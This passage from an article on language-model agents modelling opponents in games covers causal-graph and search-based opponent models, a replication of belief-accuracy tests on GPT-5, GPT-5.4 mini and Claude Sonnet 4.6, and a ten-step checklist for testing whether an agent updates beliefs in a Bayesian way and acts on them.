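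The fixed graph brought the largest drop in error, 12.6 percentage points, but the largest increase in wins came with the intermediate causes, which reduced the error by only 3.3 points. Small improvements in prediction may be decisive in a game where the closest number wins. The intermediate causes may also help the agent choose its own number in ways that the prediction error doesn't measure.

The counts in step 3 record how often the language model generates an explanation. They are not posterior probabilities, and they may reflect the model's tendencies more than the opponent's. Storing examples only after correct predictions filters out some bad reasoning but still lets in lucky guesses. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows show dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes.

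An agent can also use an opponent model in a search. *PokéChamp* (2025) uses a language model to suggest actions and predict the opponent's moves in Pokémon battles, then looks ahead from those moves. According to the paper, the accuracy of these predictions limits the program's performance, and opponents can exploit a model that doesn't change during play.

| Design | What the language model provides | What reaches the decision |
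|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the prompt | A distribution in words | The written distribution, often poorly used |
| Scored hypotheses | Descriptions and predictions | Usually the best-scoring description |
| External program | Ratings or likelihoods | A full distribution |
| Training on Bayesian play | The choice itself | No explicit distribution |
| SOM | A causal graph | One predicted action |

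### Whether newer models make the same errors

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. Sobotka and colleagues therefore used GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released between August 2025 and March 2026, to repeat the tests that don't need access to activations. All but GPT-5.4 mini wrote out their reasoning before answering.

The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better when each type had separate habits for red and blue rounds, while GPT-5.4 mini did worse. The researchers suggest that a second pair of habits gives a careful reasoner another chance to tell the types apart.

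All three models still drifted away from Bayesian updating as the game went on, though the reasoning models drifted more slowly. The preference for one letter mostly disappeared in the reasoning models. GPT-5.4 mini still favored one, but it was B instead of A.

GPT-5.4 mini acted on its stated beliefs much better than the open models did. A best response to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% with three. Sobotka and colleagues report this comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear how well the two reasoning models act on their more accurate beliefs. More capable models have come out since, but a tester can't assume that a model that acts correctly in the smallest games will also do so in larger ones.

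Renaming the actions or moving the description of the types made little difference to the accuracy of the open models' beliefs. But when the researchers presented the matrix game as a business decision by a chief executive, the smaller models became much worse at estimating the opponent's strategy. The researchers suggest that the extra story distracted these models.

### A checklist for testing an agent

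1. Choose a game small enough to compute the exact posterior. The full posterior and the most likely type should call for different actions, and the agent's usual action should sometimes be wrong. Otherwise an agent with no belief at all can pass, like the model that always defected against the random opponent.
2. Ask for the belief and the action in separate copies of the same history. Qiu and colleagues did this so that the questions could not influence later rounds.
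3. Score the stated belief against the exact posterior, using log loss and the other measures for belief networks, and do so separately for each round. If the activations are available, score the internal belief in the same way and compare the probe with one trained on the raw history.
4. Compute the best response to the stated belief, to the exact posterior and to the opponent's observed frequencies. Compare the payoffs with what the agent earned, using the goal stated in its instructions.
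5. Keep the history fixed and change the stakes, as with the size of the king-jack bet. The point at which the agent changes its action reveals the probability it is acting on.
6. Put the exact posterior in the prompt. If the actions don't improve, the fault lies in the decision and not in the update.
7. Shuffle the rounds of a match against an opponent whose strategy is fixed and does not depend on earlier rounds. The correct posterior stays the same, so any change in the agent's belief shows that it gives too much weight to some positions.
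8. Swap the action labels, reorder the prompt and retell the game as a different story.
9. Test games with more actions, longer matches and cards that stay hidden after a fold.
10. Include opponents who change strategy and opponents who are not on the list of types. Check whether the agent reports that no type fits, or becomes certain of the closest one.
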